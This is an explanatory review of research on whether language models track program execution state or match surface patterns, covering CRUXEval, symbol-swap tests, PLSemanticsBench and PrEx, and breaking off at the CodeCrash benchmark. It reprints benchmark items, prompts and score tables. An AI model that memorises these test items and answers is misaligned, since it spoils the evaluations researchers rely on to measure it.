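# World models or pattern matching in language models: evidence from tests of code understanding

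## The question and why researchers use code to study it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting text, and a good part of that text is computer code. As a result, they can often tell what a short program will return without running it. Researchers call this task *output prediction*. The model is given a program and an input and must state the exact output. Here is a small example in the programming language Python.

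```python
def f(nums):
    return sum(n for n in nums if n > 2)
```

The function adds up the items of a list that are greater than 2. For the list `[1, 3, 5]` it returns 8, but a model's correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it. The model may have gone through the list item by item and kept a running total, as the computer would. It may also have seen so many similar functions that 8 was a likely continuation. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, call these two possibilities "internal world models" and "sophisticated pattern matching" and treat the choice between them as open. The difference matters to a programmer hunting a bug, who wants to know what the code does on the unusual input that broke it. Resemblance to familiar code is least likely to help with such inputs.

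### World models and pattern matching

The term "world model" comes from research on agents that act in an environment. *World Models* (2026), a survey of that research, defines a world model as an internal predictive model of how an environment changes over time and how those changes depend on the agent's actions. For example, a robot with a world model can predict where a left turn will take it before it turns.

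Nothing in a program moves about a room, so the definition needs some translating. Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging Code World Models*, treats the running program as the environment and each executed statement as an action. The state is then the values of the program's variables together with the position that execution has reached, which is the program's *execution state*. A survey of newer kinds of code model by Maharaj, Saxena and Tamilselvam (2026), *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon*, writes the general rule as s′ ~ p(s′ | s, a): the next state s′ comes from a probability distribution that depends on the current state s and the action a. An ordinary program leaves nothing to chance, so the distribution shrinks to a function:

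s(t+1) = T( s(t), c(t) )

Here c(t) is the statement that runs at step t, and the rules of the programming language fix T. For the function above and the list `[1, 3, 5]`, the run goes like this:

```
start                          running total 0
item 1    1 > 2 is false       running total 0
item 3    3 > 2 is true        running total 3
item 5    5 > 2 is true        running total 8
return 8
```

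Each line of a program's execution trace follows from the previous line and the statement that runs next. Variable names and similarity to other programs don't affect the trace.

A language model has a *world model* of a program if it internally represents the program's execution state and how that state changes, and uses this representation to produce its answers. *Pattern matching* means producing an answer from surface features such as names, familiar code shapes or memorised examples, without tracking the state.

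The word "internal" is important in that definition. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, point out that a lookup table of move sequences could perfectly predict every next position in tic-tac-toe, but that it would be unhelpful to say the table has a model of the game. They therefore define a world model by what happens inside a network, regardless of its accuracy.

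Their definition needs a little machinery. A language model cuts its input into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one vector of numbers per token, the *hidden state*. Call the first part of the network f₁ (from the input to the hidden states) and the rest f₂ (from the hidden states to the output). Let w be what really happened in the world, in this case one run of a program, and α(w) the text that the network receives about it. The network contains a world model if some simple function g satisfies

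g( f₁( α(w) ) ) = φ(w)

where φ(w) is a simplified description of the world, for instance the running total at some step. In experiments g is usually a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen fact out of the hidden states.

Li and colleagues add conditions to keep the definition from being trivially true. An equally simple function must not be able to extract the same fact directly from the input or the output. In the small example, the running total takes the values 0, 3 and 8, but 3 is in the input list and 8 is the answer, so a probe that found either number would prove very little. With the list `[1, 3, 5, 7]`, the total passes through 8 on its way to 15, and 8 is in neither the input nor the output. There is also a causal condition that the network must use the fact, because it could carry the running total along without using it. Researchers test this by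 intervening on the network, for example with *activation patching*, which copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another to see how the output changes.

Li and colleagues deliberately limit their definition to the representation of states and leave the effect of actions for later work. It is therefore less demanding than the definition above, which includes how the state changes. Usage in the field is even looser. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that the term "world model" lacks a precise definition and calls the empirical findings mixed.

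The two explanations are the ends of a range, and one model can do some of each. Li and colleagues cite a network trained on the board game Othello, in which researchers found a representation of the board but also found that the network made its predictions using various brittle rules of thumb. They also allow for "local" world models, which work on some inputs but not others, and speculate that researchers will find nothing more general in general-purpose systems. For code, this might mean a model that accurately tracks what a program does to whole numbers but not what it does to text.

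Neither label fits a middle case well. A model might recognise the one-line function as the idiom "add up the large ones", pick out 3 and 5, and add them without keeping a running total. This shortcut works for every list of numbers, though it would fail on a loop that looks like the idiom but stops after the first match. Experienced programmers probably read a lot of code this way. So the sensible question is how far a given model tracks state and on which programs.

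### Why code suits the question

People have argued for years over whether language models understand ordinary language, and much of the argument is about definitions. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on form (text alone) cannot learn meaning. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) finds their proof convincing under some definitions of "meaning" but not others. If meaning is the relation between language and a reality outside language, then a translation system that learned only from text works without meaning, even if it has a rich internal model of the world and uses it. Under that definition, the dispute about meaning could be settled without showing whether language models have world models.

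Ahmed, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned*, avoid this problem by studying programs, which lets them set aside communicative intent and the other hard parts of natural language. A program's semantics, the computation its text stands for, is precise, so an experimenter can check an answer by running the program and needs no theory of meaning in natural language. A computer can also automatically rewrite a program as a different text with the same meaning, as compilers routinely do. This is very hard to do reliably with an English sentence.

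In one example, Ahmed and colleagues start with a small Java function, `isEqual`, that returns true if `a == b` and false otherwise. They swap the two branches, so that "return false" comes first, and blank out the comparison. The correct filler is now `!=`. The familiar `==` would still be valid Java, but it would give the function the wrong meaning. They ran tests of this kind, with code from outside the training data, on CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, two fairly small models that learn by filling in blanks. In most cases the models filled in both the original and the rewritten version correctly, and renaming the variables lowered GraphCodeBERT's performance by only a few per cent. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that such models learn something about what code computes, beyond its surface form.

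That conclusion seems a bit hasty for the `isEqual` case. "If a is not equal to b, return false" is one of the most common lines in Java, so a model could get `!=` from the words just after the blank. Ahmed and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that rewritten programs are on the whole much rarer than the originals. That is true of whole programs but less obviously true of their parts. Further experiments can settle this disagreement, which is why code is attractive for studying the question.

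Code also bears directly on Bender and Koller's claim, because one of their thought experiments concerns a learner who sees only raw program text and must work out what the programs do. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021) discusses an objection based on assertions in real code, which are lines such as `x = 3; assert x == 3` that stop the program unless the stated condition holds. Programmers mostly write assertions that pass, so a large collection of code implicitly includes many examples of programs paired with their results. The learner can therefore learn from more than form in the narrow sense.

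### Output prediction and the CRUXEval benchmark

The standard test, *CRUXEval*, also uses assertions. It contains 800 Python functions, each 3 to 13 lines long and each with one input and the matching output. Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) had a language model, Code Llama 34B, write about 102,000 candidate functions based on 69 built-in methods for strings, lists and dictionaries. They removed functions that used floating-point numbers or anything beyond the easiest integer arithmetic, depended on chance, ran for longer than two seconds, or crashed on their input. They judged that a good programmer could work through the remaining functions in about a minute each without taking notes, and they drew the 800 at random from these.

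For most models the prompt opens with an instruction to complete an assertion with a literal value, "even if the function is incorrect or incomplete", and to add nothing else. Two solved examples follow. In one, a function returns its argument unchanged, with the input 17; in the other, a function appends the letter "a" to the string "x9j". Then comes the function under test, with a last line such as `assert f([1, 3, 5]) == ??`, and the model writes out the finished line between two answer tags. OpenAI's GPT models got a shorter prompt without examples. To score an answer, Gu and colleagues execute the completed assertion. If it passes, the answer counts as correct, and the headline figure is the share of single attempts that pass. (The benchmark has a second half, in which the model sees the output and must find an input that produces it.)

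A model can take the test by *direct answering*, where it gives the result at once, or in *reasoning mode*, where it first generates intermediate steps. In early tests, reasoning raised GPT-4's score from 63% to 82% and Code Llama 34B's from 41% to 46%. Reasoning mode also makes it less clear what counts as "internal", because a model that writes down the running total after each item has put part of the execution state in its output and need not carry it in its hidden states. Some newer models are also trained on execution traces, which are line-by-line records of variable values.

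One failure that Gu and colleagues printed shows what an answer based on names might look like. The function takes two arguments, `prefix` and `s`, and returns `str.removeprefix(prefix, s)`. Python treats the first argument as the text and the second as the piece to remove, the reverse of what the names suggest. When `prefix` is a short string and `s` is a longer one that begins with it, there is nothing to remove, so the function returns the short string unchanged. GPT-4, in reasoning mode, gave the remainder of the long string. Gu and colleagues suspected that the name `prefix` had misled it. One failure can't establish that, but it is the kind of mistake one would expect from pattern matching.

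They also noticed that the choice of inputs mattered. When GPT-3.5 wrote the functions and inputs instead of Code Llama 34B, Code Llama 34B's score on output prediction rose from about 25% to 51% in that early version of the benchmark. After looking through some samples, they attributed the increase to guessable inputs, such as "abcde" where Code Llama might have written "mai2!". The functions may also have been easier, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the inputs.

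By 2026 the strongest models had nearly perfect scores on the original test. Spiess and colleagues measured about 99% for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Such scores reveal little about whether a model has a world model or matches patterns, because a lookup table with 800 entries would score 100%. Li and colleagues made the same argument about tic-tac-toe. The questions have been public since January 2024, and each function comes with a single input, so *contamination*, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, is a real possibility. In an early check, Gu and colleagues replaced all variable names with `x0`, `x1` and so on. Code Llama's scores on output prediction fell by only about two points at each of three model sizes, which they took as evidence against memorisation. They also trained Code Llama 34B on the benchmark's own functions with *different* inputs,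 and its accuracy still levelled off below 70%. For that model at least, having seen a function was evidently not enough to know what it does with a new input.

### One function, several changes

The way past a saturated benchmark is to change the questions and watch what happens to the answers. The function from the beginning will do to show the main kinds of change. The first is to rename the variables:

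```python
def f(x0):
    return sum(x1 for x1 in x0 if x1 > 2)

# f([1, 3, 5]) returns 8
```

Or the loop hidden inside `sum` can stand written out in full:

```python
def f(nums):
    total = 0
    for n in nums:
        if n > 2:
            total = total + n
    return total

# f([1, 3, 5]) returns 8
```

Dead code is code that never runs or has no effect. The two extra lines here would empty the list, and the answer would be 0, but `if False` never lets them run:

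```python
def f(nums):
    if False:
        nums = []
    return sum(n for n in nums if n > 2)

# f([1, 3, 5]) returns 8
```

The next edit is the smallest so far, a single character, and it changes the result. With the comparison flipped, the function adds up the items *less* than 2:

```python
def f(nums):
    return sum(n for n in nums if n < 2)

# f([1, 3, 5]) returns 1
```

A researcher can also keep the program the same and change its input. The original function returns 5 for `[1, 2, 5]`, because 2 is not greater than 2. In `[1, "3", 5]`, the quotation marks make the middle item text. Python cannot check whether text is greater than a number, so the function stops with a `TypeError` instead of returning a value, and the correct prediction is that error. Gu and colleagues filtered cases that produce errors out of CRUXEval, and its prompt does not mention errors. Spiess and colleagues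 added such cases.

The first three edits are *semantics-preserving*. Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CODEMORPH*, a tool for rewriting benchmark programs, give a formal definition. Let P and P′ be programs that accept the same set of inputs I. Leaving aside extra parameters that never affect the result, which they also allow, P′ is a semantics-preserving version of P if

f_P(x) = f_P′(x) for every x in I.

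A *meaning-changing edit* is a small change for which the equation fails for at least one x. Under this strict definition, even the written-out loop above changes the meaning if x can include fractions. It matches the original on whole numbers but can differ in the last digit on fractions, because Python's `sum` has rounded floating-point numbers more carefully than a plain loop since version 3.12. The size of an edit also doesn't show whether it changes the meaning. For example, `n > 2` can be rewritten as `2 < n` without changing its meaning, but not as `n < 2`.

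In practice nobody proves the equation for every input. Rao and colleagues use language models to make 26 types of edit, from renaming to splitting loops, so they compile the result and have three other models judge whether it still does the same thing. Spiess and colleagues run each edited program on its original input and compare the outputs. This shows only that the outputs match for that input, but that is the only input the model is asked about.

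The equation requires the two programs to produce the same outputs, but they can compute those outputs differently. For example, only the written-out loop has a variable called `total`. An edit can therefore preserve a program's meaning but give a model more steps to follow, and a model that tracks state but occasionally makes errors will then make more of them.

### Tests of invariance and tests of sensitivity

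These changes allow two kinds of test. A test of *invariance* makes a semantics-preserving edit and checks whether the model still gives the same answer. A test of *sensitivity* makes an edit that changes the correct answer and checks whether the model gives the new one. A model's *robustness* is the degree to which its answers stay correct under such changes.

Neither test is strong evidence alone. A model that had memorised "8" for this function would still answer correctly after the renaming and the dead code, because ignoring those edits gives the same answer as understanding that they change nothing. Rao and colleagues encountered a similar problem. They took one Python and one Go program from the public training data of the model StarCoder, made 26 versions of each with one type of edit per version, and asked StarCoder to complete them. It got about 94% right. The researchers concluded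 that single edits are too weak to cancel the benefit of having seen the code before, and went on to apply several edits to one program. But two programs are a tiny sample, and StarCoder may simply have been able to do the task.

Sensitivity tests can detect a model that has memorised the answer, because it still answers 8 after the comparison is flipped. These tests need carefully chosen inputs. For the list `[2]`, both the original function and the flipped one return 0, so a model could miss the edit and still be right. Tests that use new inputs have the same weakness. The original function also returns 8 for `[0, 3, 5]`, so a model that had memorised 8 would still be right.

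Another kind of sensitivity test keeps the program and the input the same but changes the rules of the language. If the model is told that `>` means "less than" in this dialect, the correct answer for `[1, 3, 5]` becomes 1, though every familiar feature of the code still suggests 8.

The table gives the predictions for a model that relies entirely on a world model or entirely on pattern matching. Real models do some of both, and accuracy is only indirect evidence of what happens inside a model. The last column is vaguer because a model that matches patterns can rely on different features of the code, and an edit lowers its accuracy only if it changes a feature the model is using.

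| Change | Correct answer | State tracking predicts | Pattern matching predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename the variables | 8 | 8 | Errors if the names were the cue; otherwise 8 |
| Write out the loop | 8 | 8, with some risk of a slip if there are more steps | 8 if the new shape is also familiar; otherwise errors |
| Add dead code | 8 | 8 | Errors if the extra lines distract, perhaps 0 |
| Flip the comparison | 1 | 1 | Often still 8 |
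| New input `[1, 2, 5]` | 5 | 5 | The remembered 8, or a plausible wrong sum such as 7 |
| Input `[1, "3", 5]` | `TypeError` | `TypeError` | A number, most likely 8 |
| Redefine `>` as "less than" | 1 | 1, if the model applies the new rule | 8 |

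## Programs in which familiar symbols change their meaning

Since 2023, researchers have tested models on redefined symbols, such as a `>` that means "less than". They first swapped the names of two functions, and later gave the model a complete set of altered rules.

### Two functions exchange names

Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, used an odd but legal feature of Python. The language comes with built-in functions, among them `len`, which measures the length of a list or a piece of text, and `print`, which displays a value on the screen. A program can reassign these names. Here is one of the test items:

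```python
len, print = print, len

def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

The first line swaps `len` and `print`, so `len` displays things and `print` measures their length. The model then has to continue the function. The correct continuation is `len(print(x))`, which measures `x` and displays the result. The other candidate is `print(len(x))`, which programmers would normally write. After the swap, it displays `x` and then crashes because it tries to measure the length of `None`.

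Miceli-Barone and colleagues built 1,000 items automatically from real functions in popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. For each function, they picked two built-ins, added a line at the top that swaps them, and kept the function's name and description. The original body became the wrong answer, and the same body with the two names exchanged became the right one. A model gets an item correct if it assigns the right body a higher probability than the wrong one as a continuation of the prompt, so guessing would score about 50%.

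Every model scored this way got 0%. The test covered two GPT-3.5 models and more than one size each of Meta's OPT, OpenAI's GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex, Salesforce's CodeGen, and Google's FLAN-T5. With only two choices, a model that was merely confused by the swap would have been right about half the time. These models instead behaved as if the first line weren't there.

Larger models in a family usually do better than smaller ones, but OPT and GPT-3 clearly showed the opposite pattern, called *inverse scaling*. Miceli-Barone and colleagues calculated a loss that rises as a model shifts more probability to the wrong body. The logarithm of this loss had a correlation with the logarithm of model size of 0.94 for OPT and 0.97 for GPT-3. For CodeGen, which was trained on large amounts of code, the loss hardly changed with size. Codex improved with size, but it came in only two sizes, and a correlation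 between two points is bound to be perfect. A likely reason for the inverse scaling is that larger models have learned the statistics of ordinary code more exactly, and `print` has its usual meaning there.

Chat models needed a different test because their interfaces did not provide probabilities. They were shown both versions of a program and asked which one was correct. Anthropic's two Claude models chose correctly in 10% to 18% of cases, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did so in fewer than 4%. In a few longer conversations, hints didn't help the OpenAI models.

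Miceli-Barone and colleagues concluded that the models rely on weak, mostly lexical correlations and lack a deeper understanding of Python's semantics. But the test strongly favors the words' ordinary meanings. Only one line indicates the swap, while the function's name and description still use the words in their ordinary sense, and the incorrect function body is real code that some of the models may have seen word for word in training. The researchers tested no people, so it is unclear how often a programmer in a hurry would overlook the line too.

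### Lists that count from one

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, made a gentler change. Python numbers the items of a list from 0, so `x[1]` is the second item. They asked models to work in a fictional language, ThonPy, which is identical to Python except that it numbers items from 1, as the real languages MATLAB and R do. Wu and colleagues illustrate the difference with this line:

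```python
sorted(["ab", "ba"], key=lambda x: x[1])
```

The `key` part makes the program sort the two strings by the character at position 1. In ordinary Python that is the second character, so the result is `["ba", "ab"]`. In ThonPy it is the first character, so the result is `["ab", "ba"]`.

The code problems belonged to a suite of 11 *counterfactual tasks*. In each, the researchers changed the default conditions of a familiar task, such as the number base in arithmetic, but kept the general procedure for solving it. They wrote the correct answer as f_w(x), where x is the input and w is the set of rules in force. They called w a "world model", meaning the rules of the task and not anything inside the network. They then compared a model's accuracy under the default w with its accuracy under the altered one. If the two versions are equally hard, a model with a general skill should score similarly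 on both.

A model might score low under the altered rules only because it had not understood the instruction. Wu and colleagues tested for this with a *comprehension check*, a much easier question that still has different answers under the two sets of rules. For ThonPy, they asked for the result of very simple operations, such as picking one item from a list. A model that passes the check but fails on longer programs has understood the new rule but failed to apply it throughout.

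Across the suite, GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 usually scored high on the checks but did consistently worse on the altered tasks than on the default ones. (On code, PaLM-2 often gave truncated or malformed answers, so its results there are hard to interpret.) Reasoning mode generally raised the scores but did not close the gap. The models still beat chance on most altered tasks. From these results, Wu and colleagues concluded that the models have some general ability but also rely on procedures that work only under the default conditions. This conclusion is more moderate than Miceli-Barone and colleagues', and it suits a milder test, since models have seen plenty of real code that counts from 1.

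### A small language with all its rules in the prompt

Both experiments changed one thing about Python and relied on the model's memory for the rest of the language. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, instead put every rule in the prompt. Their benchmark, *PLSemanticsBench*, uses a small language called C\*, which looks like C but has little more than whole-number variables, arithmetic, comparisons, `if`, `while` and a few statements for leaving a loop or stopping the program. The model receives a program along with the language's grammar (which defines what counts as a program) and semantics (which define what each construct does). In the main task, it must give the final value of every variable.

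The semantics consists of inference rules. This is the one for division by zero, number 19:

```
              v2 = 0
---------------------------------
⟨v1 / v2, σ, χ⟩ → ⟨ERROR, σ, χ⟩
```

The condition is above the line, and the resulting step is below it. The angle brackets contain the expression still to be computed, the current values of the variables (σ), and a list of the loops now running (χ). If v2 is 0, the division becomes an error and the program stops. Otherwise, rule 18 applies, and the expression becomes the whole-number quotient of v1 and v2. Together, the rules fully specify the function T, which takes a program from one execution state to the next.

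A three-line program shows how they fit together:

```c
int a;
int b;
a = (3 / b);
```

In C\*, a declaration gives the new variable the value 0, whereas in real C, `b` could hold any value here. To evaluate `3 / b`, one rule looks up `b` and finds 0, a second puts the 0 into the division, and rule 19 then stops the program. This style is called *small-step* semantics because each rule covers one step. Thimmaiah and colleagues also wrote the rules for the K framework, a system for defining programming languages. K evaluates operands such as `b` automatically, so its rules are coarser, and 36 of them cover what takes 78 small-step rules. In K, a single line defines the same error, `I1 / I2 ⇒ ERROR requires I2 = 0`.

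The researchers then changed the rules in two ways. Under *KeywordSwap*, operators exchange meanings in pairs, such as `+` with `-`, `*` with `/`, `<` with `>`, and `==` with `!=`. Under *KeywordObf*, characters from the Caucasian Albanian script replace the operators and keywords, and the rules define what each character does. Hardly any text exists in this script, so a model should have no learned expectations, or *priors*, about its characters. *KeywordSwap* makes the rules in the prompt conflict with associations from training, while *KeywordObf* only removes the familiar symbols.

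Like Wu and colleagues, Thimmaiah and colleagues first tested whether the models could read the rules. The models had to match each rule to one of five English descriptions, and each description to one of five rules. Most were nearly perfect, even with the swapped rules. Thimmaiah and colleagues also tested whether the rare characters lowered scores because each takes up several tokens. When they used single-token symbols instead, GPT-4o-mini's scores fell by another one to three points, so the length of the characters did not explain the low scores.

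People adapted 162 of the programs from coding problems and replaced the variable names with random strings. A language model translated 165 from C++, and a *fuzzer*, a tool that generates random valid code, produced another 165. The median length is 19 lines for the first group, 106 for the second and 794 for the third.

KeywordSwap nearly repeats the identifier swap on models from 2025. The table gives the percentage of human-written programs for which a model got every variable right.

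| Model and mode | K: ordinary | K: swapped | K: new symbols | Small-step: ordinary | Small-step: swapped | Small-step: new symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B, direct | 29 | 4 | 12 | 25 | 5 | 12 |
| Llama-3.3 70B, reasoning | 75 | 3 | 56 | 77 | 2 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, reasoning | 93 | 21 | 72 | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| QwQ 32B, reasoning | 98 | 71 | 82 | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini, reasoning | 100 | 41 | 84 | 100 | 63 | 95 |
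| GPT-5-mini, reasoning | 99 | 79 | 94 | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning | 100 | 97 | 94 | 99 | 98 | 100 |

Models that answered directly did poorly throughout, and not only because of the altered symbols. Qwen2.5 32B, which also answered directly, got 50% of the programs right with no rules in the prompt and 29% when the prompt included K rules for *ordinary* C\*. Those rules didn't change the correct answers, so the long technical prompt itself must have lowered accuracy.

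In reasoning mode, Llama-3.3's score fell from 75% to 56% when the programs used new symbols, and to 3% when familiar symbols had their meanings swapped. Both versions require the model to look up what a symbol does and run the program accordingly. Asking the model to write out its steps had raised its score under ordinary rules from 29% to 75%, but it did not help when the meanings were swapped.

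Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, lost at most three points to the swap on these short programs. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that scaling alone would not give models a deep understanding of code. Gemini's result doesn't quite refute this, because newer models differ from older ones in their reasoning training as well as in scale. But it does show that language models don't inevitably fail when symbols are swapped.

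Longer programs brought the problem back. On the programs that a language model had translated, Gemini's score with K rules fell from 94% to 85% under the swap, and on the fuzzer's programs it fell from 69% to 26%. With new symbols, the scores fell less, to 91% and 49%. A small risk of reverting to the ordinary meaning at each operator would add up over a long run, but it can't fully explain the larger drop on the fuzzer's programs, because their median run is only slightly longer than that of the translated programs, at 190 steps against 180. Their code, however, is more than seven times as long and has loops and conditions nested six or seven deep. People don't write programs like that, so the unfamiliar structure may also be lowering the score.

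The scoring also makes the drop in accuracy look somewhat larger than it is, because a program counts as wrong if even one variable is wrong. With K rules and new symbols, Gemini got 49% of the fuzzer's programs right, but it got an average of 85% of the variables in each program right. With the swap, it got an average of 53% of the variables right.

### Does the program run, and if not, which rule does it break?

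Giving every final value of a long program is hard even under ordinary rules, so a model may fail for reasons unrelated to the rules. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) use a much simpler task, *PrEx* (Program Executability Prediction). The model receives the same grammar and rules and must judge whether a program runs without an error and, if not, name the rule it breaks.

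Marinov and colleagues took 491 valid programs from PLSemanticsBench and made five faulty copies of each. Every copy contains one error:

- a `break` outside any loop
- a `continue` outside any loop
- a division by zero
- a modulo (remainder) operation by zero
- the use of a variable that the program hasn't declared

The test set has 2,946 programs in six equal groups, and random answers score 16% to 18%. An answer is correct only if both the verdict and the rule number are right. In one five-line program, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B recognised the modulo by zero but cited rule 24 instead of rule 23, so it got no credit.

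The two rule changes are the same as before, except that each new symbol is now a single token, such as a star for addition. The models were all open, had at most 32 billion parameters, and came from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Ministral families. The table shows accuracy in per cent for some of the larger models with the K rules.

| Model and mode | Programs | Ordinary rules | Swapped operators | New symbols |
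|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B, direct | human-written | 90 | 75 | 32 |
| | translated | 80 | 69 | 29 |
| | fuzzer | 65 | 37 | 24 |
| Ministral 3 14B, reasoning | human-written | 99 | 79 | 91 |
| | translated | 97 | 78 | 81 |
| | fuzzer | 88 | 54 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, reasoning | human-written | 99 | 81 | 72 |
| | translated | 95 | 75 | 52 |
| | fuzzer | 73 | 48 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, reasoning | human-written | 99 | 77 | 98 |
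| | translated | 98 | 75 | 92 |
| | fuzzer | 89 | 58 | 68 |

The easier task under ordinary rules solves the problem Marinov and colleagues set out to address, because the best models are nearly perfect on human-written programs. Any loss under altered rules therefore has to come from the alteration. Reasoning mode helped here too, especially with the new symbols, which greatly raised the error rate when models answered directly.

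Overall, the new symbols did more harm than the swap. On human-written programs, the median loss across all models and both notations was 32 points for new symbols and 19 for the swap. This seems to contradict PLSemanticsBench, where the swap did far more harm. The difference probably comes from how the swap affects this task.

A faulty copy might contain the line `a = (3045 / 0)`. Under KeywordSwap, `*` means division, so the same error is written as `a = (3045 * 0)`, which looks harmless. The other four errors look the same as before, because `break`, `continue`, `%` and variable declarations keep their ordinary meaning. A model that ignored the swap would therefore miss the divisions by zero, which make up a sixth of the test, or about 17 points. It could still get nearly everything else right, except for a few cases where a swapped comparison decides whether a faulty line runs.

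The three best models that Marinov and colleagues tested lost between 18 and 27 points to the swap on human-written programs, about what one would expect if they had ignored the new operator meanings. The fall in accuracy on division by zero under the swap also supports this explanation. A loss of 20 points in PrEx may therefore well reflect the same complete failure as Llama's fall from 75% to 3% in the final-state task. The new symbols, by contrast, change the appearance of four of the five errors, so accuracy can fall much further if a model can't look up what a symbol means.

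DeepSeek-Qwen 32B had little trouble looking up the meanings of new symbols. With the K rules, it scored 98% on human-written programs with new symbols, compared with 99% under ordinary rules, but only 77% with swapped operators. Ministral in reasoning mode showed the same pattern more weakly. Qwen2.5-Coder instead lost more accuracy with new symbols than with swapped operators.

PrEx is limited as a test of world models because it mainly tests whether a model applies the rules it is given, and only occasionally whether it tracks execution state. Several of the errors are visible in the program text, such as a `break` outside any loop, and the model can often find them without working out any values. Marinov and colleagues intended this, to separate judgement about the rules from the work of tracing a long execution.

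### A strong prior or a missing world model

Suppose a model fails on swapped operators. It is tempting to conclude that it has no world model of the program, but a short example shows why this doesn't follow:

```c
a = 6;
b = 2;
c = (a + b);
d = (c * b);
```

Under the swapped rules, `+` subtracts and `*` divides, so `c` is 4 and `d` is 2. A model that answers 8 and 16 is wrong, but it may have tracked every value correctly under the ordinary function T rather than the altered one. A model that recognised a familiar calculation and guessed would probably give the same answers. Because the swap changes only T, failure shows that the model didn't adjust T, but not whether it tracks state.

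Wrong answers could be more informative than accuracy. A model that follows the new rule for `+` but reverts to the usual meaning of `*` would answer 4 and 8, and one that reverts only for `+` would answer 8 and 4. These errors are hard to produce without computing each step from the result of the previous one, so many of them would suggest that the model tracks state but applies the new rules unreliably.

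There is good evidence that strong priors explain much of the failure. The models could match the swapped rules to their descriptions, and in reasoning mode they did far better with new symbols than with swapped ones. With swapped operators, QwQ 32B got 71% of the human-written programs right when Thimmaiah and colleagues gave it the rules in K notation, but only 7% when they used small-step notation. An inability to track state is very unlikely to explain this gap, since QwQ scored 98% with either notation under ordinary rules.

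One possible reason is that K writes the mathematical operation as `+Int`, which distinguishes it from the program's own `+`. The small-step rules use `+` for both, which is probably confusing in a swapped rule. But o3-mini did better with the small-step rules (63%) than with K (41%), so this explanation can't hold for every model.

Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Code over Words*, study the same problem outside programming. They use the term *semantic inertia* for a model's failure to suppress what it learned in training when the current rules contradict it. They use the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, in which the rules are blocks of text that the player can push. While the blocks read WALL IS STOP, nobody can walk through a wall. If the player rearranges them to read WALL IS YOU, the player controls the wall.

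To measure the inertia, Xu and colleagues compared two probabilities for a model's next move in 45 game situations:

ΔP = P(move that follows from the rules) − P(move that fits ordinary associations)

A negative ΔP means that the model favors a word's ordinary association over its new meaning. When Xu and colleagues described the situation in English, Llama-3 70B had a ΔP of −0.18 and showed more inertia than the 8B version, another case of inverse scaling. When they expressed the same rules as code, its ΔP rose to +0.29, and larger models did better than smaller ones. They attribute the change to code stripping the words of their everyday associations.

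This may be true of a word like "wall", but KeywordSwap suggests that using code does not in itself protect against familiar associations. Models did worst with `+` and other familiar operators, and `+` has an even more fixed meaning in code than "wall" has in English. The difficulty seems to depend on whether the particular symbol already has a strong association in the form in which it is presented.

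Xu and colleagues also had models play the game. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 58% of the levels whose rules fit common sense and 13% of those whose rules contradict it. Gemini 3 Pro solved 62% and 13%, and people solved 96% and 82%. People also did worse on the contradictory levels, which suggests that these levels are somewhat harder in themselves or that people have some inertia too, but the models' scores fell much more. Each group had only 45 levels, so 13% is six levels, and the results also depend on planning a route, which has little to do with inertia.

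In a further experiment, a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, learned to write the game's current rules as a Python program, which a separate search procedure used to plan the moves. The system solved 60% of the contradictory levels after ordinary training and 76% when the training put extra weight on pairs of examples with identical maps but opposite rules. On the common-sense levels, the same change raised the success rate only from 89% to 93%. Because the extra gain came mostly where rules and associations conflict, at least part of the original failure was a habit that about 600 training pairs could weaken.

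Strong priors don't explain all of the errors. New symbols have no old meaning to suppress, yet Llama-3.3 got only 12% of the programs right with them in direct answering. Even in reasoning mode, most models lost accuracy with new symbols, and every model lost a lot on the fuzzer's programs. The models must lack something else here, perhaps the capacity to keep dozens of unfamiliar definitions in use while running a program. If a model can execute code only in a familiar notation, its world model, if it has one, is rather narrow.

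Success under the swap is easier to interpret than failure. When Gemini 2.5 Pro gets 97% or 98% of the human-written programs right, it must have used the rules in the prompt, because remembered outputs and the usual meanings of the symbols lead to wrong answers. It may have applied the altered rules step by step, or it may have first translated the program into ordinary C by replacing each `+` with `-` and so on. Most people would probably translate first because it's easier. The model could then predict the translated program's output as it would for any normal program, by tracking its state or by recognising familiar code.

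## Misleading comments, renamed variables and dead code

Swapping `+` and `-` changes what a program computes but leaves its text looking familiar. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead changes how programs look while keeping their results the same. If a model tracks state, such edits should hardly affect its score.

*CODECRASH* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the same study, describes the 1,279 questions. Each of CRUXEval's 800 short functions supplies one question. The other 479 come from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark based on programming-contest problems. They use 85 programs that people submitted to the practice site LeetCode, so each program appears with five or six inputs on average. These programs are more complex than CRUXEval's functions, and some use nested functions or outside libraries. The researchers tested 17 models from OpenAI, Anthropic,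 Google, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta. They also tested three *reasoning models*, which generate a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, even when not asked to.

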